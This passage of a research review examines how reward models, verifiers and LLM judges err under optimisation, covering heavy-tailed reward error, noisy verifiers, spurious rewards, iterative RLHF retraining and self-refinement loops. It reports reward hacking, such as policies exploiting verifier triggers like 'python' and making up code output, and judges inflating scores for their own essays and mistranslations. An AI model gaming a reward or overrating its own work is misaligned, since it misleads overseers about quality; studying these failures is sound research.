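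The formula is a straight line, so quality either rises throughout or falls throughout. For quality to rise and then fall, the relationship between the judge's score and quality must change as scores increase. For example, the score may mostly reflect facts among ordinary drafts, with adjectives deciding the winner only among the highest-scoring ones.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied the other possibility, heavy-tailed error, in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose one text in 1,000 has an error above 10 and one in 8,000 has an error above 20, while quality is still normally distributed, with a quality above 5 in only about one in 3.5 million texts. A text that scores above 10 is then almost certainly an average text with a huge error. If the error were normal, the same score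 would typically come from 5 points of quality and 5 of error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, if quality and error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the average quality of texts above a score threshold returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without bound.

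A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If we extend the example, one text in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such texts 1% of the time and otherwise behaves normally raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. If the errors are rarer and larger, it can gain the same 10 points with a KL divergence of 0.002. The quality of its text barely changes, because almost all of the text is the same as before.

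Kwa and colleagues checked two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of answers would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. If these models are typical, the measured declines more likely come from errors that depend on the text's quality. Kwa and colleagues also say that errors don't seem to be independent of quality in practice.

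### Adding noise to rewards

Reinforcement learning on maths and code uses a verifier, which marks each answer right or wrong, so researchers can add errors and count what they cost. If the verifier accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the expected reward is a for a wrong answer and 1 − b for a right one. The difference between them is

$$J=1-a-b$$

When a grader wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect ones, J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is 0.6. Randomly flipping 20% of preference labels also shrinks a small gap between preference scores to about 0.6 of its size. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, predict that noise mainly slows learning while J is above zero, that learning stops when J is zero, and that the policy learns wrong answers when J is negative.

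Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short programs and corrupted the test results in different patterns. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of verifier errors, including a maths experiment by Lv and colleagues. The experiments use different tasks and measures, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

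| Study | Random noise added | Score without noise | Score with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups of answers, with every result in the group reversed | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of answers, reversed one by one | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions, with all rewards reversed | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Rad and colleagues | J = 0.3, mostly right programs rejected | 20.8 | 16.0 |
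| Rad and colleagues | J = 0.3, mostly wrong programs accepted | 20.8 | 14.6 |

Reversing the rewards of 10% of answers individually did more harm than reversing the rewards of 30% of whole groups. Much of the difference arises because GRPO scores each answer relative to its group. If all eight answers to a question are right, they earn equal rewards and the policy doesn't change. Reversing all eight rewards keeps them equal. But reversing only one gives a correct answer a normalised score of −2.6, against +0.4 for the others, so the policy learns to avoid it. However, most comparisons between noise patterns used only one or two runs.

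The small losses in the table don't show that training tolerates noise in general. Plesner and colleagues' 95% interval for the effect of 20% group noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed at 30% noise, where J is still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi report a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

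That last study used a KL penalty, and with such a penalty noise causes a lasting loss of accuracy. For example, a policy might start out right 30% of the time, with β at 0.5 and a reward of 1 for each answer the verifier accepts. The best KL-penalised policy is then right 76% of the time with a perfect verifier, but only 59% of the time when J is 0.6. More training steps wouldn't close the gap. Lowering β to 0.3 would, because it reduces the penalty in the same proportion as the noise reduces the reward for being right.

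### When random rewards seem to work

At J = 0 the reward contains no information, so a policy shouldn't improve. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewarded answers by coin toss and found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved anyway. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing or got worse.

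Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers, though it couldn't run any. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those were right more often than the others. After training on random rewards, it did so in up to 96%. Starting every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but made the Llama models perform much worse.

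Researchers disagree about why random rewards would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which limits how far one update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% relative increase, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so common behaviour has more room to grow. When they turned clipping off, the runs no longer improved reliably.

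Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got the opposite result from the same model, which often improved without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at least 17 times smaller than the rest of the training signal. They argue that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training. In a group of G answers with n correct ones, the expected loss of useful signal is

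$$\frac{n\,(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct, and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are correct. In every case, this equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have supplied. The formula can explain why a strong model's accuracy fluctuates less, but not where an average gain would come from.

Contamination may also explain the gains, since the model may have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of problems when given the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that part of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to a prompt format that had lowered its initial score. Chen and colleagues saw similar gains in a distilled Llama model, but its parent models were contaminated too.

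Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies* to avoid leaked answers. They took two versions of one OLMo model, saved shortly before and after the start of a later training stage with more task-focused data, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained an average of 13.7 points over 16 runs, while the earlier version gained 2.9. Leaked problems and the quality of the sampled answers can't explain this difference, so it must come from what the later version had already learned.

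Mao and colleagues also emphasise their best runs, one of which rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain in that group of runs was only 4.5 points. To pick the best of 16 runs, a developer has to test them against correct answers, and that selection supplies the information the rewards lacked.

### Errors that more data doesn't remove

Suppose readers prefer the shorter of two paragraphs 60% of the time. If 20% of the labels flip at random, 56% still favor the shorter paragraph. If 20% of the labels instead come from people who always choose the longer paragraph, only 48% favor the shorter one, and the reward model learns the wrong order. The second case corrupts fewer labels (12% rather than 20%), but a million more comparisons with the same bias would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong order.

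*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors in training on decimal sums. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in one format, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Accepting wrong answers was worse when the policy could learn to trigger the mistake. When the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stalled. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the policy wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training without verifier errors.

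Shao and colleagues also rewarded every answer that contained "python", and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. A biased reward pushes every policy towards the same habit, but whether that hurts depends on how well the policy does when it follows the habit. A verifier's initial error rate is a poor guide to its later one, because a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers at first will accept them constantly once the policy has learned how to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, so an inconsistent evaluator can be somewhat harder to exploit.

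Real labelling errors often fall between random and systematic. People are most likely to err on close pairs, and Wu found that these errors do the most harm. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

Adding more judges may not help much either, because their errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a panel of nine leading language models was worth about two independent votes. If the correlation is the same for every pair of judges, it is about 0.44, and a panel of any size would be worth no more than about 2.3 independent votes.

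## Whether retraining removes an evaluator's errors or reinforces them

Retraining the reward model can remove a systematic error that more labels on the same text would not, because the new labels cover what the policy now writes. But the policy's text also limits what the next reward model can learn.

If labellers mark down "truly fascinating", the next policy may write more plainly, or it may switch to another inflated phrase, such as "a marvel of nature", that labellers have not yet compared with anything. Either can happen even if the labels are accurate.

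### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan treat the loop as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing text, and the reward model responds by fitting labels on that text. If training took this response into account, it would maximise

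$$F(\theta)=J\big(\theta,\phi^{*}(\theta)\big)$$

J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, θ stands for the policy's weights, and φ*(θ) for the weights the reward model would have after retraining on that policy's text. A change in θ affects F in two ways, so the gradient has two terms:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^{*}}{d\theta}$$

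The first term is the change in reward when the policy writes different text and the reward model stays the same. The second, the steering term, is the change in reward that occurs because different text produces a different reward model. PPO and similar algorithms compute only the first term, since they hold the reward model fixed within each round. Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure that can result.

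They prove that keeping both terms amounts to ordinary training on a different reward, which they call the effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^{*}}(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\ \mathcal I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

𝓘(x, y) lists how much each of the reward model's weights would shift if the policy wrote the text y slightly more often. The vector ḡ lists how much the policy's average score changes with each weight. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A text's effective reward is therefore its current score plus the effect that labelling more of it would have on the policy's later scores.

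If the labels are accurate ratings, an overrated text usually has a negative steering term, because labelling it would lower its score and the scores of similar texts. An underrated text usually has a positive one. But the exact term measures the policy's average score, not the reward model's accuracy, so an overrated text would get a positive term if lowering its score happened to raise the scores of the policy's other texts. Looking ahead to retraining therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

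Computing the exact term means inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model, which is impractical. The method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), uses a cheaper correction that considers only a text's effect on its own score:

$$-\gamma\,\big(r-U\big)\,\lVert\nabla_{\phi} r\rVert^{2}$$

U is the text's true value and γ is a weight the developer chooses. The squared gradient norm, ‖∇r‖², measures how far one training step on the text would move its score. This version always lowers the score of an overrated text, so the odd bonus can't occur. With a squared norm of 2 and γ at 0.5, it changes the choice between these two texts:

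| Text | Proxy score | True value | Correction | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | −0.5 × 3 × 2 = −3 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Ordinary training favours A, and the corrected score favours B. The corrected scores equal the true values only because γ times the squared norm is 1 here. With γ at 0.25, A would score 6.5 and still win, and with γ at 1 it would score 2, far below its true value. The correction mixes the true value into the score, so someone has to know the true value to apply it.

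A second version of FPO, called lookahead, avoids this by comparing the text's scores under the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the text was probably overrated. Suppose A's score fell from 8.6 to 8 and the weight on that change is 4. The corrected score is then 8 − 4 × 0.6 = 5.6, and B wins again. This reasoning holds approximately when the reward model has just trained on the same text, but it has usually just trained on other texts.

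### Tests of the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first ran a simulation in which ten numbers represented a text and true quality peaked at one point. The reward model, a neural network with two layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent samples, with 5 new ones in each of 4,000 rounds. Under ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak, then drifted away. With the correction, which used the true quality, it reached the peak.

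They then changed the reward model and its data, without any correction, to find the cause. Widening each layer to 256 units largely removed the failure. Storing 500 samples instead of 1 did not reliably prevent it, but storing every sample, 20,000 by the end, let the policy approach the peak even with the small reward model. This fits Ackermann and colleagues' argument about a reward model that can score length only along a straight line. If such a model is trained only on recent text, correcting its scores there makes them less accurate elsewhere, and the policy can later return to the region where they are inaccurate.

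The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. This assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked in the simulation. The lower-compute correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as one computed with the full matrix, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions).

Their language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and ran for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers, one was selected using a score, and the policy was trained to imitate it. A frozen copy of the same Llama model served as the oracle, standing in for human labellers. It compared the selected answer with a reference answer, and the reward model was trained on the result. The researchers then tested three trained policies on the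 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with another language model as judge.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO consulting the oracle, against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO with lookahead, against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO consulting the oracle, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

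The first row overstates the benefit of anticipating the reward model's response. The version that consulted the oracle used its evaluations of all eight candidates, while ordinary training got one label per round, so the extra labels may explain some of the difference. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it shows a small effect. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, a two-sided test would give about 0.06, and the training used a single random seed.

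The oracle also used an unusual measure of quality, the probability that the frozen Llama assigned to an answer. Following the oracle therefore kept the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. The resulting model became cautious on some questions. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it declined to answer, whereas the ordinarily trained model correctly said that none do. The researchers compared the trained policies only with one another, so we can't tell from this test whether ordinary retraining made the policy worse than the untrained model.

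### A bias that faded in the fifth round

Few developers would pay for thousands of rounds of retraining, but *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) followed one bias through just five rounds with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers first trained the model so that its better answers usually contained an irrelevant keyword and its worse answers usually did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers in place of people.

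When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. It still ranked the keyword answers higher because they were better, but a ranking records only which answer was preferred, so the reward model learned to favour both quality and the keyword. In the first set of comparisons, 41% of pairs had the keyword only in the preferred answer and 0.1% had it only in the rejected one. When 20 crowdworkers labelled 1,000 prompts, the corresponding shares were 36% and 1%.

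By the end of the first round, nearly every answer contained the keyword. In each later round, the researchers added comparisons of the best policy's answers, retrained the reward model on all the data so far, and restarted the policy from the original model. The keyword spread about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and retraining largely suppressed it in the fifth.

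Hahm and colleagues attribute the delay to the policy now using the keyword almost everywhere, so that most new pairs had it on both sides and gave no information about it. If this were true of every added pair, pairs with the keyword on only one side would have fallen from 41% of the data to about 14% by the fifth round. The reward model therefore need not have learned that the keyword was worthless, because the evidence in the keyword's favour had become a smaller share of the data.

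Dilution may be a fragile remedy. In a separate best-of-n test, the keyword spread even when lopsided pairs made up only 5% of a dataset of otherwise ordinary comparisons. Dilution also slowed the rise in the policy's win rate against the original model in the fifth round. A more direct remedy would be to compare equally good answers with and without the keyword. GPT-4.1 would mostly have preferred the answer without it, but the policy rarely produced such pairs.

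The researchers deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Even when the keyword answers were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 raised the keyword's share from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

### Retraining without new labels

The labels in that experiment came from outside the loop, but Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, retrained a reward model on the policy's text with no new labels. They argue that optimisation is useful because it finds hard examples. They prove that, under certain conditions, a training step that raises the policy's reward also raises the reward model's loss, so the policy produces difficult texts without a separate search. However, one of those conditions is that optimisation exposes the reward model's errors,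 so they assume a large part of what they need to prove.

SAVE gives the reward model a second output that predicts the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above this prediction count as good and those below it as bad, with close cases left out early in training. Training then pushes the two groups' scores further apart. SAVE raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, and the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark that adjusts for answer length, from 51.7% to 54.2%.

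SAVE cannot detect when the reward model has misjudged a hard example. Suppose the predicted average for the bread prompt is 1.5, the gushing paragraph scores 2.4 and the plain one scores 1.2. The gushing paragraph goes into the good group because it scores above the average, and training raises its score further. The method can still help where most of the reward model's judgments are right, much as training on majority votes helped with maths. A benchmark of fixed answer pairs would show that improvement but could miss the particular texts from this policy that this reward model overrates.

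*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a similar test in which the last layer of a reward model was repeatedly retrained on labels made from the model's own scores. This worked only slightly better than leaving the reward model unchanged, which the paper attributes to the self-made labels. Results improved more when the reward model also received information from inside the policy.

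### A loop with no errors to correct

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, remove evaluator error altogether. They assume that the developer knows exactly what share of readers prefers any answer to any other, which is better than the best possible retraining. They then study repeated rounds of identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO. With some symbols changed to avoid a clash with earlier ones, the next policy gives answer i a probability of

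$$\pi_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;\pi_t(i)^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\Big(\eta\sum_j \mu_t(j)\,P_{ij}\Big)$$

P_ij is the share of readers who prefer answer i to answer j. The distribution μ_t of comparison answers draws a fraction λ from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The update strength η is 1 divided by the weight on the KL penalty. The developer measures that penalty from the original model if α is 0, from the latest policy if α is 1, and from a blend of the two otherwise.

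If 70% of readers prefer the first of two answers and η is 1, each round adds 0.2 to the log-odds of the first answer. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy settles at giving the first answer 55% of the time when α is 0, 60% when α is 0.5 and 88% when α is 0.9. When α is 1, the probability reaches 98% after 20 rounds and keeps approaching 100%, even though 30% of readers prefer the other answer.

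The evaluator is right about which answer is more popular, so this is a loss of variety rather than overfitting in the sense used so far. It still matters for retraining, because labellers have no different answers to compare if the policy always gives the same one.

Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose readers prefer an accurate paragraph to a vivid one, the vivid one to a brief one, and the brief one to the accurate one, each by 70 to 30. No paragraph beats both of the others, so the policy can keep moving from one to the next. If all comparisons use the current policy's text, this oscillation begins once η exceeds 8.7 with α at 0, or 3.8 with α at 0.9. With α at 1, it begins at any η. A KL weight of 0.1 means an η of 10, so the policy can oscillate at ordinary settings.

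Chen, He and colleagues also ran 3,000 rounds on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a public collection of rated answers. Oscillation and loss of variety both increased with α and with η times λ, as the theory predicts. Only 118 of the 5,042 sets of four answers contained a cycle, even though they compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles more likely. Loss of variety therefore seems to be a more common danger than oscillation.

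Ackermann and colleagues got their best results by measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy, which corresponds to α = 1, and their policy was still improving slightly after five rounds. The theory describes where the loop ends up, so it is consistent with these results but gives a reason not to extrapolate from five good rounds to fifty.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Source of labels | Data kept | Rounds | Result |
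|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Larger reward model | All, in the best runs | 4 | Overfitting shrank, with little gain after the third round |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small reward model | True value | Last 50 samples | 4,000 | The policy drifted away from the peak |
| Gauthier and colleagues, small reward model | True value | All | 4,000 | The policy approached the peak |
| Hahm and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | All | 5 | The bias spread, then faded |
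| Wang and colleagues | The reward model itself | Latest batch | Every training step | Accuracy rose by 1.3 points |

The experiments in the first two rows agree where their settings overlap, although their results look contradictory. Gauthier and colleagues never restarted their simulated policy, and their reward model discarded old samples. Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they restarted the policy and kept old samples. Larger reward models did better in both studies. Size wasn't the only factor, since even Wolf and colleagues' smallest reward models, with a hundredth of the gold model's parameters, improved over four rounds.

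Whether retraining appears to work can depend on the number of rounds. If Hahm and colleagues had stopped after three, retraining would have looked useless against the bias toward the keyword. A sixth round might have brought the bias back. When a policy uses the keyword only sometimes, it can produce pairs in which only the better answer contains it, and those pairs could teach the next reward model to favour the keyword again. Nobody has run a sixth round, so this is a guess, but it would be a reason to keep checking for a bias after it seems to have gone.

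Whether retraining removes an evaluator's errors probably depends most on where the labels come from. In all but the last row of the table, the labels came from a source that did not share the error under study. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, often preferred answers with broken web links. A larger reward model would learn that preference more accurately, and a complete history would preserve it. Once the policy adds links to most of its answers, each new round of labelling gives the reward model more pairs in which the preferred answer has a broken link.

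## Whether a draft keeps improving as it is revised to a judge's comments

Revising a single draft doesn't change the model's weights, so a judge's odd preference can harm only that draft. The best-known method for revising a draft in a loop is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which uses three prompts to have one model write a draft, comment on it, and rewrite it to follow the comments. Examples in the prompt for comments show the model how to identify a phrase to change and suggest how to change it. Each rewriting prompt includes all earlier drafts and comments. The loop runs for at most four rounds and stops sooner if the comments indicate that the text is good enough.

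Madaan and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 points. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | First draft | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
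| Speeding up a program | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Solving school maths problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The first three rows show how often judges preferred each version. People compared some of the outputs blind, and GPT-4 judged the rest. Its choices matched people's fairly well.

Maths solutions hardly improved because the model rarely found its mistakes. ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of them. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

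Most of the benefit came early. Averaged over the three models, the share of programs that ran faster rose from 22.0% to 27.0% in the first round, but only to 28.8% by the third. Acronyms didn't improve steadily because a revision could make one aspect better and another worse. The loop therefore scored each aspect and used the scores to choose a version.

In the program task, ChatGPT sped up 23.9% of programs on its first attempt and 24.8% when it rewrote them repeatedly without comments. Vague comments raised this to 26.0% and specific ones to 27.5%, so specific comments account for about three quarters of the total gain. In 35 cases where refinement failed, the comment pointed to the wrong place in 33% and suggested a bad fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out a good suggestion incorrectly.

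### Correcting an answer without outside information

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) discussed loops like Self-Refine and asked why a model that can spot a mistake makes it in the first place. They found that some earlier studies had used an answer key to end the loop as soon as the model's answer was right. They ran up to two rounds of correction with and without the key.

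| Model and test | First answer | Corrected, with the key | Corrected, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When an answer key shows which answers are wrong, correction can only help, because the model never reconsiders a right answer. Without the key, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones on the maths problems than wrong answers to right ones. The common-sense test is multiple choice, and its wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to review its answer can push it towards another option. Something similar probably happens with prose, because a judge that has to comment on a good paragraph will usually find something to change.

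Huang and colleagues also repeated the required-concepts task. In the original experiment, the comment prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did, so part of the apparent gain came from instructions missing from the first prompt. With a better first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt and 75.1 after refinement. The same kind of model had scored only 67.0 after refinement in the original experiment. If the judge's requirements are known in advance, it is better to include them in the first prompt, which also takes one call to the model instead of seven.

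Letting several copies of a model criticise each other didn't solve the problem either. When both methods used nine responses, debate got 83.0% of the school maths problems right, while a majority vote got 88.2%.

The paper's title claims more than some later results support. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models. The models often corrected these errors before finishing the answer, even without special training in long reasoning. But a model may notice a planted error more easily than one of its own, because it might never have made the planted one itself.

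*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of newer models, gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and GPT-4.1 judged which items an answer met. Revising for up to five turns without comments changed scores little. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 31%, gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Some models did better on law.

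When each new prompt listed the items the last answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4% by the fifth turn. Most large models passed 90%. So these models could follow comments they were given but couldn't work out for themselves which items were missing.

The second result needs some caution, because the comments came from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used for grading. Revising to those comments could therefore raise an answer's score even if it read no better. Six experts with doctorates judged 96% of a sample of checklist items appropriate, so meeting them probably did improve the content, but the scores are much weaker evidence about whether the answers were well written.

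### Five rounds on a college essay

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of the bread paragraph's problem in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge gave marks and comments, and the author rewrote the essay. The rubric covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, with marks out of 10 for each and for the essay as a whole.

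The researchers varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. This gives four combinations and 92 essay histories per model.

The researchers hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities and gave them the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same history. A second judge, which the researchers call the offline judge, used the same model and rubric but was given only one essay at a time and did not influence the revisions.

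With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop gave the original essays about the same marks as people did, then raised its marks as the rounds went on. Human marks stalled, then fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas in which both sets of marks kept rising. For depth, detail and style, human marks levelled off after one round or dropped in the last few.

In one revision history printed in the paper, for example, a student describes walking to school in a storm to lead a choral speaking practice that almost nobody attended. In the original, the sky brightens but the student feels "a shadow enveloping me". The first revision replaces the shadow with "an overwhelming sense of disappointment" and otherwise mostly rewords the essay. The judge raised the essay's mark for detail from 5 to 8.

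The judge then asked for deeper reflection on how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The original essay ends with a joke about finishing in the top three. The author model kept it but added two sentences after it, about building trust and "fostering an environment of motivation and collaboration". The judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9. In the next round the author model returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its mark for detail from 9 to 7, so the judge's marks also varied by chance.

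The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, even though it was the same model as the judge that saw the conversation. If GPT-3.5 simply rated flowery prose highly, the offline judge would have overrated the revised essays too, so the inflation must have come from seeing the conversation. One plausible reason is that a judge that has just asked for reflection gives credit for any sentence that looks like an answer to its request.

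The comparison between the four combinations also supports this. Judge and human marks diverged when author and judge both saw one earlier round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one model had more history than when both saw one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each combination had only 23 essays, so the gap in the mixed settings may have been smaller rather than absent.

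The problem was smaller with GPT-4. It still gave higher marks than people did in the middle rounds, but human marks rose again towards the end. Both models are now several generations old, and two models are too few to show that the problem shrinks as models become more capable.

There is less evidence on whole essays for newer models. In *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, Johnson (2025) asked Gemini to read one of his blog posts, decide how to improve it, make the changes, and repeat this ten times. He thought the second and third revisions were the best. From the seventh round on, Gemini mostly swapped one word for another, and he found the final version so awkward and pretentious that he went back to his own draft. This is one writer's opinion of one post, but the rise and fall in quality resembles what Pan and colleagues found. Neither Johnson nor Lee and colleagues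 had independent readers rate prose after every round, so we can't tell from their results at which round a current model's essays are best.

### A rising score on an unchanged translation

Translation makes the judge's error easier to measure than essay writing does, because a translation can be plainly wrong. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six models translate into English from Yoruba and three other languages with limited training data, then criticise and revise their own translations for ten rounds. A perfect translation scored 0, each minor error cost 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. They define self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own text and the true score:

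$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat q_i-q_i\big)$$

Here q̂_i is the score that the model gives translation i, and q_i is its true score. For most of the experiment, the researchers estimated the true score by automatically comparing the translation to a human one. A graduate student also marked 50 Yoruba translations per model before and after the ten rounds.

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
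|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations didn't measurably improve, so the growth came from the models scoring them higher. In one case, the correct translation described four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes, but GPT-4's described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "without diabetes" to "non-diabetic" and "added" to "elaborated". The human score was −11 before and after these changes, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0.

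Part of this growth could be luck. Xu and colleagues kept a revision only if the model's own score went up, so chance inflates the final score as it does in best-of-n. The highest of 11 scores for equally good texts averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value. GPT-4's bias grew by 6.5 points, so a standard deviation of about 4 points, less than the penalty for one major error, would be enough to produce that growth. This calculation is rough because scores can't go above 0. Selecting revisions by score can't explain the results for essays, because Pan and colleagues kept every revision.

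Letting a judge reject revisions is still useful, because a loop that keeps every revision can make the text worse. *Refine-n-Judge* (2025) tested a model that kept refining its answers without a judge. A one-sentence description of summer kept getting longer, and across the test the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons. Results were better when a judge could reject a revision. Such a judge can block changes it can identify as bad, but its final score is too high to use as a measure of quality.

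The models' English in Xu and colleagues' experiment did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to an automatic measure. The sentence about rats now reads better but is still wrong, which could mislead a reader who doesn't know Yoruba.

Revision worked much better when the comments came from a system that could see a correct translation, rather than from the model itself. The comments gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to fix it. The score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, and translations by all three models kept improving over five rounds. GPT-4 could correct the sentence when given the location of its errors, but someone who already has a correct translation doesn't need the loop.

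### Rewriting without a judge

Rewriting has effects of its own, so a judge's comments can't account for every change in these loops. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase 100 translations by another system, with instructions to put the sentences in their own style, not to improve them. The translations got worse, but the models rated them as better than before. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before paraphrasing them.

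Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied how rewriting changes the certainty of a claim. They had five models rewrite 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from radiology reports. In one example, a report mentions chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature in an X-ray, but the paraphrase by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model states it as the cause.

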